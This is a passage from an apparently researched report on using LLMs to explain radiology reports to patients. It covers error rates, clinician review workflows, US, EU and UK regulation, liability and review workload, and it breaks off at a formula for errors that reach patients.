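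The physicians' answers are also a good argument for AI explanations. They preferred the radiologist's report for themselves in 74% of ratings and called the AI text at least "correct" in only 72%, yet in 81% they thought the AI version was better for the patient. None of them found an AI text with the wrong breast or the wrong BI-RADS category. They seem to have judged that a slightly imperfect explanation is more useful to a patient than an exact report the patient can't follow, which is reasonable as long as the imperfections are minor.

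### What reviewed explanations can show about unsupervised use

In several of these studies, clinicians checked or edited the explanations before anyone else read them.

| Place | Source | Model | How understanding was measured | Check before readers saw the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Prucker and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Ratings | Radiologist reviewed every text and corrected errors |
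| Vermont | Berigan and colleagues | Gemini | Ratings | Team edited 41 of 51 summaries |
| Kiel | Horr and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ratings | Two radiologists reviewed the text |
| UCSF | RSNA | ChatGPT | Ratings and test | Radiologist reviewed all three texts |
| Milan | Magni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ratings and preference | Physicians rated the texts, with no edits described |
| Colorado | Sunshine and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ratings and test | None described |
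| Online (US) | Alarifi and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 | Test | None described |

The Munich and Vermont trials, the two in the table that gave patients explanations of their own scans, therefore tested AI drafts combined with clinician review. In Vermont, four out of five patients with a Gemini summary read an edited version, usually with suggestions about prognosis, treatment or causes removed.

In Munich, the radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the explanations, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They graded 4% as having a severe factual error and 4% as having a severe omission. Depending on how many had both, between four and eight of the 100 LLM-written explanations had a severe fault. That is well above the 0.9% pooled rate for clinically significant errors, perhaps because follow-up reports on cancer are complicated. According to the Technical University of Munich,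 the team corrected the errors before patients read the text.

Patients would probably have liked the uncorrected versions almost as much, because the short sentences and plain words came from the LLM and patients can't usually see the errors that a radiologist removes. The benefits in these trials may well carry over to unsupervised use, but the trials can't measure the harm because the radiologists had already removed most of it. In the wider literature, Naidu and colleagues found 28 studies of LLM summaries for patients within supervised workflows, and the amount of revision the summaries needed varied with the clinical setting.

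Studies without review don't fill the gap, because they used too few texts. At the pooled rate, a set of ten explanations has about a 9% chance of including at least one clinically significant error, and adding readers doesn't raise that chance. The UCSF survey had 1,815 participants but only three explanations, and Alarifi and colleagues had 803 participants but only one explanation. Such studies can measure how much a typical explanation helps people, but they will nearly always miss the rare one that seriously misleads.

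### Anxiety, phone calls and follow-up

An unexplained report can do harm too. In Colorado, patients who had read only the original report missed the radiologist's main point 40% of the time. Jae Ho Sohn, the senior researcher on the UCSF survey, told RSNA that patients and colleagues had described how distressing it was to read reports alone. Juan Serna, the survey's lead author, said the risk was that patients wouldn't know what was normal.

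Professionals may overestimate this distress in some groups. In *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants*, volunteers who received reports on their research scans had an average anxiety of 15.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, significantly lower than the researchers and ethics board members had guessed. But research volunteers usually have less to fear from a scan than patients being checked for cancer.

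It is unclear whether AI explanations reduce anxiety. In the UCSF survey, anxiety fell after people read the explanation of each of the three reports, and it also fell in the study of 800 patients. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, it was nearly the same in the two groups, at 3.24 with the AI version and 3.23 with the original. Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. The UCSF volunteers read the explanation after the report, when the shock might have worn off anyway, whereas Alarifi and colleagues compared separate groups.

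Alarifi and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on the quiz were slightly more anxious. They call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that jargon can protect patients from worry. The evidence for this is weak. All the participants were reading about a stranger's brain. The correlation was 0.18, so quiz scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in anxiety, and the people who got the clearer text were no more anxious than the others.

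Lower anxiety isn't always a good sign. In the UCSF survey, anxiety fell even with the explanation of a report that was highly suspicious for cancer. A radiologist had reviewed that explanation, so the relief probably came from knowing what would happen next. But an explanation that wrongly called the finding harmless would also have calmed people, probably more. An anxiety score is only useful alongside a test of whether the patient understands how serious the finding is.

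The same caution applies to phone calls. After reading the explanations, more of the UCSF volunteers said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day. The shift was largest for the report with complicated but non-cancerous findings and smaller for the suspicious one, which is the right pattern. If real patients did the same, doctors would save time. Other studies found weaker effects. In Vermont, the groups didn't differ significantly in their need to search online for what the report meant. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients compared original reports with AI summaries. Those who read about a simple case had slightly fewer follow-up questions after the AI version, but the difference could have been due to chance.

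Attendance at follow-up is probably the most important outcome for someone with an indeterminate finding. Magni and colleagues cite a 2005 study that linked poor understanding of abnormal mammogram results to missed follow-up. The UCSF volunteers improved most in understanding the next step, and explaining that step clearly might prevent some delayed diagnoses. No trial seems to have tested whether it does. Yee reports in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* that the Munich team wants future research to examine whether better comprehension leads to greater engagement and better health.

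## When do laws and professional bodies require a clinician's review?

Laws and professional bodies mostly don't require a clinician's review, and none of the US, EU or UK rules below makes a clinician read every AI explanation before the patient does. California lets a hospital omit a warning label if a licensed provider has read the message. US device rules are also lighter for software that gives its output to a professional first. A few states delay some cancer-related results for up to three days, which gives the doctor time to call the patient but doesn't require a call.

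### California: a label, or a review

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is the state law that applies most directly. It covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health status (Counsel Stack, *California § 1339.75*). Except for messages about appointments and bills, every AI message must include a statement that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The statement must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message.

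Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The provider can be a nurse or a pharmacist, and doesn't have to be the radiologist or the ordering clinician. The law doesn't define a review, and it doesn't require the reviewer to open the radiology report, look up the patient's history or record what they checked.

AB 3030 therefore doesn't require review, but it lets a hospital omit the AI label if a clinician reviews the explanation. This gives hospitals little financial reason to choose review. If a hospital sends 1,000 AI explanations a day and a clinician spends one minute on each, review takes almost 17 hours of clinical time every day, whereas having software add the label costs almost nothing. A hospital might still choose review because it is safer, but patients may then no longer learn that AI wrote the text, even if the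 reviewer missed an error.

Licensing authorities enforce the rule against facilities and clinics, and the state medical boards enforce it against physicians. The rule doesn't give patients a right to sue.

A second California law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires the same kinds of provider to take reasonable steps so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI decision support informs care. It also bans them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people.

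Until July 2026, the bill would also have required reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The final version protects a clinician's ability to disagree with the AI, but the clinician can still approve a draft without reading it closely.

It is unclear how far AB 1979 applies to AI explanations. It exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgement, and its definition of decision support excludes patient education that doesn't require a licence. Replacing "nodule" with "small spot" probably falls under both exclusions, but telling a patient whether they need another scan probably doesn't. Putting "cannot exclude malignancy" into plain words is a harder case because it looks like translation but involves a good deal of judgement.

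California has also rejected a stricter approach in mental health care. SB 903 would have let AI score a questionnaire but left the interpretation to a licensed professional. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part to requiring direct approval of routine screening determinations, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

**Other states**

In Texas, clinicians who review the AI's work must still disclose the use of AI, whereas in California the review removes that duty. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. They must review the records that the AI creates and tell their patients that they use it. HB 149, in force since January 2026, adds a general duty to disclose AI used in a health care service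 or treatment.

SB 1188 comes closest to requiring review. But it may not apply to most AI explanations, because putting a radiologist's finished report into plain language arguably isn't a diagnostic use. Utah has a narrower rule that requires people in licensed professions to disclose high-risk uses of generative AI, such as personalised medical advice.

### When is the software a medical device?

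The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Depending on the risk, the maker may need FDA clearance before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance isn't binding. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

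1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A radiology report counts as medical information. The full text of the guidance, in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of a report stating that a BI-RADS category 4 lesion is present. An LLM that works only from the report can therefore meet the first two conditions, while a model that reads the scan itself fails the first.

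Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third criterion. The guidance classes it as a device because Congress wrote the exemption for users who can check the advice and overrule it. A doctor can compare "repeat CT in 3 months" with the guidelines and the patient's history, but most patients can't. Even professionals tend to trust automated suggestions too much (automation bias), and the guidance gives this as a reason why professionals must be able to see how the software reached its answer.

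**What changed in 2026**

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still doesn't meet the third condition, but FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

One of FDA's examples is software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a report summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If the software also analyses the image, FDA's oversight resumes.

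Law firms disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, but its assessment also covers new guidance on wellness products and FDA's withdrawal, on 7 January, of a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software. For AI explanations, Covington's reading seems right, since software that advises patients is still a device. The guidance says FDA will treat such software consistently with several existing policies, but the 29 January version still lists the withdrawn document among them.

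### A glossary, a rewritten report and a chatbot

The table applies the California and FDA rules to three tools that a California hospital might offer without clinician review. Regulators haven't ruled on these exact cases, so the entries are interpretations of the rules.

| Tool | California | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary of terms | No label for fixed definitions; probably a label if AI writes them from the patient's report | Probably not a device |
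| Rewritten report | Label and a route to a human | Unclear |
| Chatbot that advises on follow-up | Label throughout the chat; AB 1979 may prohibit it from January | A device, though FDA may choose not to enforce |

**The glossary** is the easiest case because FDA's general policy on device software excludes patient education, even when the software selects material to suit the patient. A tool like Stanford's RadGPT could plausibly fit that exclusion if it only educates patients.

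**The rewritten report** is harder to classify because the FDA guidance has no example of one. A faithful rewrite adds no recommendations, and the patient already has a right to the report. But LLMs often add follow-up advice, as the Stanford stress test found. FDA looks mainly at the maker's intent, as shown by the tool's design and marketing, so an occasional invented recommendation wouldn't necessarily make the tool a device. A company that promised to tell patients what their findings mean and what to do next would have a weaker case that its tool isn't a device.

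A hospital can reduce the doubt by sending the draft to a clinician first. FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that gathers care instructions to help a professional assemble a patient's discharge papers. The patient eventually reads those papers too, but a professional decides what goes in them. An AI draft that a clinician edits and sends looks similar.

On paper, a chatbot that tells a patient "You should have another CT in three months" is fairly clearly a medical device, because it is making a recommendation to a patient. FDA's list of devices includes an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, partly because the user isn't a professional. But device status wouldn't require a clinician to take part in the conversation. FDA might ask the maker for evidence that the chatbot is safe and effective, and a chatbot with good enough evidence could then answer patients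 on its own.

### The EU and the UK

Whether EU device law applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but the law has no equivalent of the US exemption for professional decision support. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. A chatbot that recommends follow-up would probably qualify, a glossary probably wouldn't, and the rewritten report is again uncertain.

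From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Its human oversight duties for high-risk medical devices aren't yet in force. They require people who can monitor a system and step in, which is less strict than requiring someone to read each output.

UK medical device rules are based on older EU law. In 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes, NHS England said that software that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but software that summarises with generative AI probably is. The same reasoning could apply to AI that rewrites radiology reports for patients. A hospital that followed this reasoning would need a product that complies with the device rules, but would not need a clinician to sign off every explanation.

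### Laws that delay sensitive results

The federal access rule generally bars US hospitals from holding reports back so that a doctor can look first, but state law can require a delay. Reed Smith's *Texas Senate Bill No. 922* explains that a hospital following such a law doesn't breach the federal rule, because the federal definition of information blocking excludes practices that are "required by law". The terms below come from Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025) for Kentucky, the text that the Texas Legislature passed for Texas, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026) for Colorado's bill.

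| | Kentucky | Texas SB 922 | Colorado SB26-162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 72 hours | Until the third day after the result is final | Three business days |
| Radiology reports covered | Reasonable likelihood of showing a malignancy | Same | Ordered to diagnose or monitor cancer |
| Earlier portal release | If the provider directs it | No exception | If the provider authorises it or the patient asks |
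| Status | In force since April 2022 | In force since September 2025 | Passed the Senate 29–5; stalled in the House |

Reed Smith adds that California has a delay law too, while Pennsylvania requires direct notification of patients about significant imaging abnormalities.

Under the Texas delay, a report that a radiologist signs on Friday afternoon can appear on the portal from the start of Monday, which gives a family doctor who doesn't work weekends no working time to review it first. Colorado counts its delay in business days, which would avoid this problem. Texas law also exempts anyone who fails to comply with the delay from civil, criminal and administrative liability and from professional discipline.

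The definitions are hard to apply to indeterminate findings, such as an 8 mm nodule with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of cancer. The Texas law doesn't set a threshold for "a reasonable likelihood of showing a finding of malignancy", so hospitals have to choose one. Colorado's test is easier to automate because software can read the reason for the scan from the order, but the test would miss a suspicious nodule found by chance on a scan ordered for another reason.

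**The case for and against waiting**

Supporters argue that patients should hear difficult news from someone who can explain it. A speaker in the Texas Medical Association's *TMA’s First 2025 Legislative Victory Protects Sensitive Test Results* (2025) says results are rarely as "black and white" as cancer or no cancer. Lisa Frizell, a sponsor of the Colorado bill, told the state Senate that a radiologist had thought a finding of hers was cancer. Her doctor called the next day, and further tests ruled out cancer, CBS News reported.

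The main objection is that most patients don't want to wait, as the survey cited by Pollock and colleagues found. At the Colorado House hearing, all four people who spoke only for themselves opposed the bill, while the state's medical and oncology societies supported it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-162* (2026). The sponsors then asked to postpone the vote, and the bill seems to have lapsed when the session ended later that month.

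The American Medical Association's *States move to give patients more control over test results* argues that patients should be able to choose how they get their results. Colorado's exception for patients who ask would have given them that choice, with waiting as the default. The Texas law has no such exception for the portal, although Reed Smith notes that staff can still give the result immediately by phone or in person.

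A delay gives the clinician time to check the AI explanation or call the patient, but it doesn't require either. The report and the explanation could still appear on the portal on the third day without anyone having looked at them. A delay also covers only a minority of reports, so someone with an alarming spine or heart result would still see it at once.

### What professional bodies ask for

Radiology bodies have mostly addressed related questions, such as when to release reports and who answers patients' queries. The American College of Radiology also runs a recognition programme for hospitals that use imaging AI, and asks them to have a governance group, keep an inventory of tools, and test and monitor the tools locally. None of this requires a clinician to approve each AI explanation. UK radiologists would find such a requirement hard to meet if the UK's Royal College of Radiologists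 is right that departments are already short of capacity for patient queries.

Professional bodies also disagree about how strict the law should be. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. The California Medical Association joined a coalition against an earlier version, according to the California Assembly, and the California Radiological Society opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, opponents argued that the bill was too rigid for fast-changing tools already in wide use and failed to distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one.

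### Who is liable for a bad explanation?

Court decisions on AI explanations of scans are hard to find, so it is unclear how courts would handle a claim that one harmed a patient. In the US, the patient would probably rely on ordinary negligence law and have to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. That could be difficult if, for example, the portal also displayed the correct report. AB 3030 has no provision protecting a hospital from such a claim because it used the AI label the law requires.

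Review could shift some of the risk to the reviewer. Suppose an LLM turns "recommend CT in 3 months" into "you may want another scan", a nurse approves it, and the patient's cancer goes undetected for a year. The hospital or the software company could argue that the nurse should have caught the error. California's AB 2575 would have limited this kind of defence for clinical decision support, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected to the bill's provision on retaliation against clinicians who override AI, and didn't discuss the defence in his veto message. Existing liability rules therefore still apply, and a clinician has some reason to hesitate before approving hundreds of drafts a day.

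EU law is about to make claims against developers easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. Patients injured by defective software won't have to prove that the developer was negligent, but they will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them.

### The chatbots these rules leave out

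AB 3030 applies to health care providers, so it doesn't cover a patient pasting a report into ChatGPT at home. OpenAI doesn't have to add the label or tell the patient how to reach a clinician, and no clinician reviews the answer. The Texas disclosure duties for health care also apply to practitioners and providers.

Some California rules do apply to the companies. AB 489, which the governor approved in October 2025 (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025)), bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. From January, AB 1979 will also place "health care chatbots" under the state's medical confidentiality law. The bill's author had ChatGPT and Copilot in mind, because both were offering to connect to people's medical records. But the definition covers only chatbots marketed as supporting health services, so ChatGPT's health feature probably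 qualifies, while a general chatbot that answers a question about a scan may not. The duty is to keep the information confidential, so a company can comply even if its chatbot gives a wrong answer.

FDA's rules could in principle go further, since a chatbot that recommends follow-up to patients looks like a medical device. But whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use, and OpenAI says its health product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a general chatbot can say the same with more justification. FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to how a company designs and promotes its product, but the 2026 guidance doesn't discuss general-purpose chatbots that explain medical records.

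The rules are therefore lightest where supervision is weakest. A California hospital that puts a cautious, well-tested explanation on its portal must label it or have someone review it. But a patient who finds that explanation too vague can ask a general chatbot whether the nodule is cancer, and the answer requires neither a label nor a review.

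## How does review by a clinician before release work?

The ordering clinician usually reads the LLM's draft explanation, corrects it and sends it through the portal. The radiologist's report isn't held for this review, so if the clinician takes two days to get to the draft, a US patient will usually have the report for two days without an explanation.

### From the result to the message

The best-documented example is at Stanford Health Care, which built its tool on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The tool covers laboratory, imaging and pathology results.

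In *How Stanford Healthcare prescribes AI to streamline the clinician and patient experience* (2026), Aditya Bhasin, who leads the hospital's software development, says the system creates a draft as soon as a lab result arrives. Epic, which makes Stanford's record system, has since built its own assistant, Art. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, Art drafts its note while the clinician is looking at the result.

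Stanford's LLM drafts explanations from the result and a set of prompts. It apparently also receives some earlier results, because one clinician praised the tool for pulling up historical data. It seems to receive little information from recent appointments, since clinicians asked Stanford to add more context from visit notes. A draft could therefore miss something the doctor and patient recently agreed on.

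The clinician opens the draft in the same system that holds the report and the rest of the patient's record. In CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says the hospital tells clinicians what kinds of error to expect and how to watch for them, but he doesn't mention a checklist. A hurried reviewer might only check that the draft reads well, but a thorough one would check that its findings, certainty and follow-up match the report, and then compare it with the patient's history and treatment plan.

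The clinician can then send the draft unchanged, edit it, write something else or send nothing. Armitage (2025) reports in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* that Stanford doesn't require anyone to use the tool. Nobody else has to sign the message, and Sharp says the clinician alone is responsible for its accuracy.

Sharp describes what Stanford tells clinicians about the AI's role but does not describe what it tells patients. California does not require an AI label on messages a clinician has reviewed, so patients may not know that an LLM wrote the first draft.

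Hospitals that want to tell patients more can use an American College of Radiology handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*. It explains that the AI works from the radiologist's final report, not the images, and that the original report remains the official record. It also warns that a summary can contain mistakes and that the AI may not understand why the doctor ordered the test. The handout doesn't say whether a clinician has checked the summary, which many patients would want to know.

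### How Stanford's clinicians used the tool

Stanford first tried the tool with 10 primary care physicians for a month, then with 24 for another two months. Sharp, who put the number of physicians in the initial pilot at about 40, told CAP Today that roughly half used the tool consistently. The others wrote their own comments or wrote none. He considered this a success because the people who used the tool valued it.

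By June 2025, about 300 primary care providers were using the tool. Stanford had also begun trials in dermatology and gastroenterology, where many pathology reports are simple and repetitive. It had not yet tried the tool on complex cancer or blood-disease pathology, so the experience so far comes mostly from easier results.

The fullest evaluation is *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025). Between January and March 2025, 244 primary care clinicians used the AI drafting tool at least once, and 93 of them answered a survey.

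| Statement | Clinicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 84.9% |
| I expect to use it long term | 82.8% |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| It produces higher-quality explanations | 72.0% |
| It improves efficiency | 71.0% |
| It is useful for imaging results | 63.4% |
| I use it frequently | 58.1% |
| It is ready for broad use | 53.8% |
| It makes me want to send comments more often | 41.9% |

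These results probably make the tool look better than it is, since clinicians who gave up on it had less reason to respond. The 54 who said they used it frequently were 58% of respondents but only 22% of everyone who tried it.

Accuracy drew the most complaints, with 13 of 16 written comments negative. Six of the 11 comments about completeness were also negative. One clinician wrote that the drafts left out some lab results and addressed others incorrectly. Another disliked the phrase "common for your age". An LLM explaining an imaging report can also add this kind of reassurance when nothing in the report supports it.

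Most of the specific complaints were about blood tests. Only three comments dealt with imaging, two positive and one neutral, and one of them called the radiology drafts the most helpful. Three comments are very little evidence, but imaging drafts may well be easier to get right, because a radiology report already contains an expert's interpretation, whereas the LLM has to interpret the numbers in a blood panel itself.

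Shah and colleagues surveyed clinicians' opinions but didn't count the errors in the drafts or measure how much clinicians changed them. So the study can't show how many patients would have received a wrong explanation without the review.

### Does a draft save time?

The Stanford clinicians estimated a median saving of 1.1 minutes per result, but individual estimates ranged from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. One clinician already had a shortcut for inserting stock text and found the AI slower.

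Such estimates of time saved can be far too high. In another Stanford pilot, an LLM drafted discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors. Physicians felt they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but judging by computer logs, they saved about three at best, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. The physicians also reported significantly less burnout, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), so a draft may make the work easier without making it much shorter.

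If the clinicians explaining test results overestimated by the same proportion, they would actually save about 20 seconds. Memorial Hermann reports that Art saves even less, an average of nine seconds per comment. Its clinicians have used Art to write more than 55,000 messages since a pilot in December 2025. At nine seconds each, that comes to about 138 hours saved across the health system.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have a longer track record, with similar results. Physician's Weekly describes a study of 162 clinicians who used an average of 20% of the drafts and did not spend less time reading or writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, nearly all drafts needed edits and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

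Good explanations could save time by preventing questions. Memorial Hermann says that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from Art's draft. That reduction would matter more to a busy clinic than nine seconds, but the clinicians chose when to use Art and may have chosen it for simpler results. Patients who were falsely reassured would also send fewer messages. At Stanford, however, one clinician used the tool less because patients replied with more questions.

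### What reviewers change

In a study at Emory University, Hanzhou Li and colleagues gave 100 outpatients access to explanations of their own scans. GPT-5 wrote the explanations, radiologists on the team edited them, and the study measured the editing. The Journal of the American College of Radiology published the results, but the figures here come from an account by RT Medical, which sells radiology software.

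On average, the reviewers removed 24.75 words from each summary and added 0.13. They mostly cut surplus language and possible hallucinations.

Deleting text works well against invented advice, which was the most common kind of addition in the Stanford stress test. But it can't restore a missing finding or a dropped "suspicious", or explain how a previous cancer changes the meaning of a nodule. The averages could mean that GPT-5 left out very little, or that the reviewers concentrated on what was on the page and didn't look for what was missing.

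If reviewers mainly delete text, a hospital could reduce their work by asking the LLM for shorter drafts. Stanford's clinicians might welcome that, since six of their seven comments on length were negative.

How often reviewers need to edit the explanations varies widely. Naidu and colleagues contrast the Vermont trial, where reviewers heavily edited the summaries, with studies in oncology clinics and among Dutch outpatients, where the explanations typically needed only minor edits. The models and reports differed, and the reviewers' standards probably did too. A reviewer who deletes every sentence that goes beyond the report will edit far more than one who corrects only mistakes.

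**What patients think of unreviewed text**

The Emory team also asked patients whether they would be comfortable with AI summaries that no physician had edited. According to RT Medical, 28% said "somewhat comfortable" and 26% "very comfortable".

Many patients had reservations about unreviewed text, as Li and colleagues conclude, but a small majority, 54%, were at least somewhat comfortable with it. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the study can't establish whether most patients in general would accept unreviewed text. These patients had also seen only edited summaries and had to imagine unedited ones. They might have answered differently if they had just read 25 extra words of speculation about their own scans.

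Naidu and colleagues found that patients generally accepted AI-assisted communication when clinicians' oversight was explicit. A hospital that relies on this acceptance should tell patients whether anyone has read the explanation.

### Should the radiologist or the ordering clinician review it?

The radiologist can check the explanation against the images, and the ordering clinician can check it against the patient.

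| | Reporting radiologist | Ordering clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation match the scan? | Can look at the images again | Usually relies on the report |
| Does it convey the right degree of doubt? | Knows what the wording meant | Has to interpret it or ask |
| Does it fit the patient's history and symptoms? | Knows what is on the request form and in the records | Has usually examined the patient |
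| Is the next step right? | Knows what the report recommends | Knows what the patient's doctors plan |
| When could the review happen? | When signing the report | When opening the result, often after the patient |

When reviewing the AI's explanation, a radiologist's knowledge of what they meant in the report may be more useful than their access to the images, because the radiologist who wrote "cannot exclude malignancy" knows how concerned they were.

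However, a radiologist could easily approve an explanation that matches the report but not the treatment plan. In the sarcoma study, radiologists and the tumour board often recommended different next steps, which suggests that this problem isn't limited to rare mix-ups.

Radiologists are better placed than ordering clinicians to review the explanation in time. If the radiologist approved it while signing the report, the explanation and the report could reach the portal together. An ordering clinician's review would often come too late, because many patients open the report before the clinician does.

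Reviewing the explanation adds less work for the ordering clinician than for a radiologist. The ordering clinician has to read the result anyway and often writes to the patient about it, while explaining results to patients would be a new job for most radiologists. Researchers quoted in Health Imaging's *Large language models make radiology reports more patient friendly* say it would be difficult to have radiologists produce patient-friendly reports in the current medical system.

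Ordering clinicians review the AI's explanations in daily practice at Stanford and Memorial Hermann, while radiologists have reviewed them in research projects such as those at Emory and in Munich. Morris Panner of Intelerad told Hardner that the radiologist must stay involved at every step. No trial seems to have had ordering clinicians and radiologists review the same explanations.

Either the radiologist or the ordering clinician could probably review the explanation of a clear-cut result. For an indeterminate finding, the ordering clinician seems the better choice, because what the patient should do next depends heavily on their history. That only works if the clinician asks the radiologist about ambiguous wording instead of guessing.

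### How much staff time would it take?

If a hospital produces 1,000 imaging reports a day and a clinician spends two minutes reviewing each explanation, the reviews take about 33 hours a day. If the hospital scans seven days a week and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, it would need about six full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

The two-minute review time is an assumption, because the figures from Stanford and Memorial Hermann measure time saved, not time spent reviewing. Reading speed gives a rough check. Adults read about 240 words a minute, and in the spine MRI study by Khazanchi and colleagues, the average report had 412 words and the average explanation had 400.

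| What the reviewer does | Time per explanation | Hours per 1,000 reports | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims a short explanation | 1 minute (assumed) | 17 | 2.1 |
| Reads a 400-word explanation of a report they have just written | 1.7 minutes | 28 | 3.5 |
| Spends the planning figure of two minutes | 2 minutes | 33 | 4.2 |
| Reads both the explanation and the 412-word report | 3.4 minutes | 56 | 7.0 |

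Two minutes is not enough to read a long report and its explanation once, let alone look through the patient's record or make corrections. For a simple X-ray, it is probably longer than needed. In one experiment, radiologists took an average of 34.2 seconds to read a chest X-ray without AI help, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. A two-minute review would take more than three times as long as reading the image.

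The burden also depends on how many people share it. Six full-time reviewers would be a visible new cost. If 250 ordering clinicians each reviewed four explanations a day, each would spend only eight minutes, but the total would be the same 33 hours, and many of them already struggle with full inboxes.

The budget depends on how much clinician time review adds to what clinicians do now. Suppose they already write to patients about 400 of the 1,000 reports. At Memorial Hermann's rate, starting from a draft would save nine seconds on each of those, or one hour in total. The other 600 patients currently get no message, so reviewing their explanations would add 20 hours. The hospital would therefore need 19 more hours of clinician time a day to provide explanations to 600 more patients.

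### Is it practical to review everything?

The case against universal review starts with staff shortages. *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* argues that most clinical fields, and radiology in particular, lack the capacity to add plain-language summaries to their reports. LLMs appeal to hospitals because they remove that work, but requiring a clinician to read every output brings some of it back. RT Medical also concludes from the Emory study that mandatory physician review limits how far a hospital can expand the service.

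Delay is at least as serious an objection. In the Vermont trial, patients waited a median of 2.94 to 4.21 days for their simplified reports, and Naidu and colleagues attribute this partly to the editing. An explanation that arrives three days after the report can still correct a misunderstanding, but it comes too late to help a patient trying to understand the jargon alone on the first evening. A hospital with reviewers on duty could be much faster than a small research team, though evenings and weekends would remain a problem.

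Supporters of review can answer that much of this work is already part of a clinician's job, since someone has to read each result and decide what to do about it. A draft also gives the clinician a start on telling the patient. Memorial Hermann's 55,000 messages show that clinicians can review many drafts, apparently without spending more time on each comment. But the messages cover only results that clinicians chose to comment on, so they don't show that the same staff could review an explanation for every report.

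Better drafts could reduce editing. In Dartmouth research on AI replies to patients' messages, a method called TADPOLE reduced editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). But the reviewer still has to read the whole draft to know whether it needs a change, so the time per explanation can't fall much below the reading time. Hospitals could also give the task to nurses or other trained staff, whose time costs less, but these staff would know less than the ordering clinician about the treatment plan and less than the radiologist about the scan.

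Stanford's tool is optional, so clinicians don't have to review more AI explanations than they have time for. A clinician reviews every explanation before it goes out, and one who is too busy doesn't send one. This protects patients from unreviewed text, but some get only the radiologist's report, which they can paste into an unsupervised chatbot. A hospital that promised an explanation with every report would have to find more time for review or let clinicians read faster, in which case they may miss more errors.

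## Do reviewing clinicians catch the errors?

Reviewing clinicians catch some errors but miss many. In the experiment closest to this task, primary care physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted messages they reviewed. There seems to be no published experiment measuring how many planted errors clinicians catch in AI explanations of scans. All the evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from studies of replies to patients, draft radiology reports, written diagnostic cases and mammograms.

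### How many errors get through?

The catch rate is the share of erroneous explanations that a reviewer detects. If reviewers correct every error they detect, then:

errors reaching patients = error rate of drafts × (1 − catch rate)

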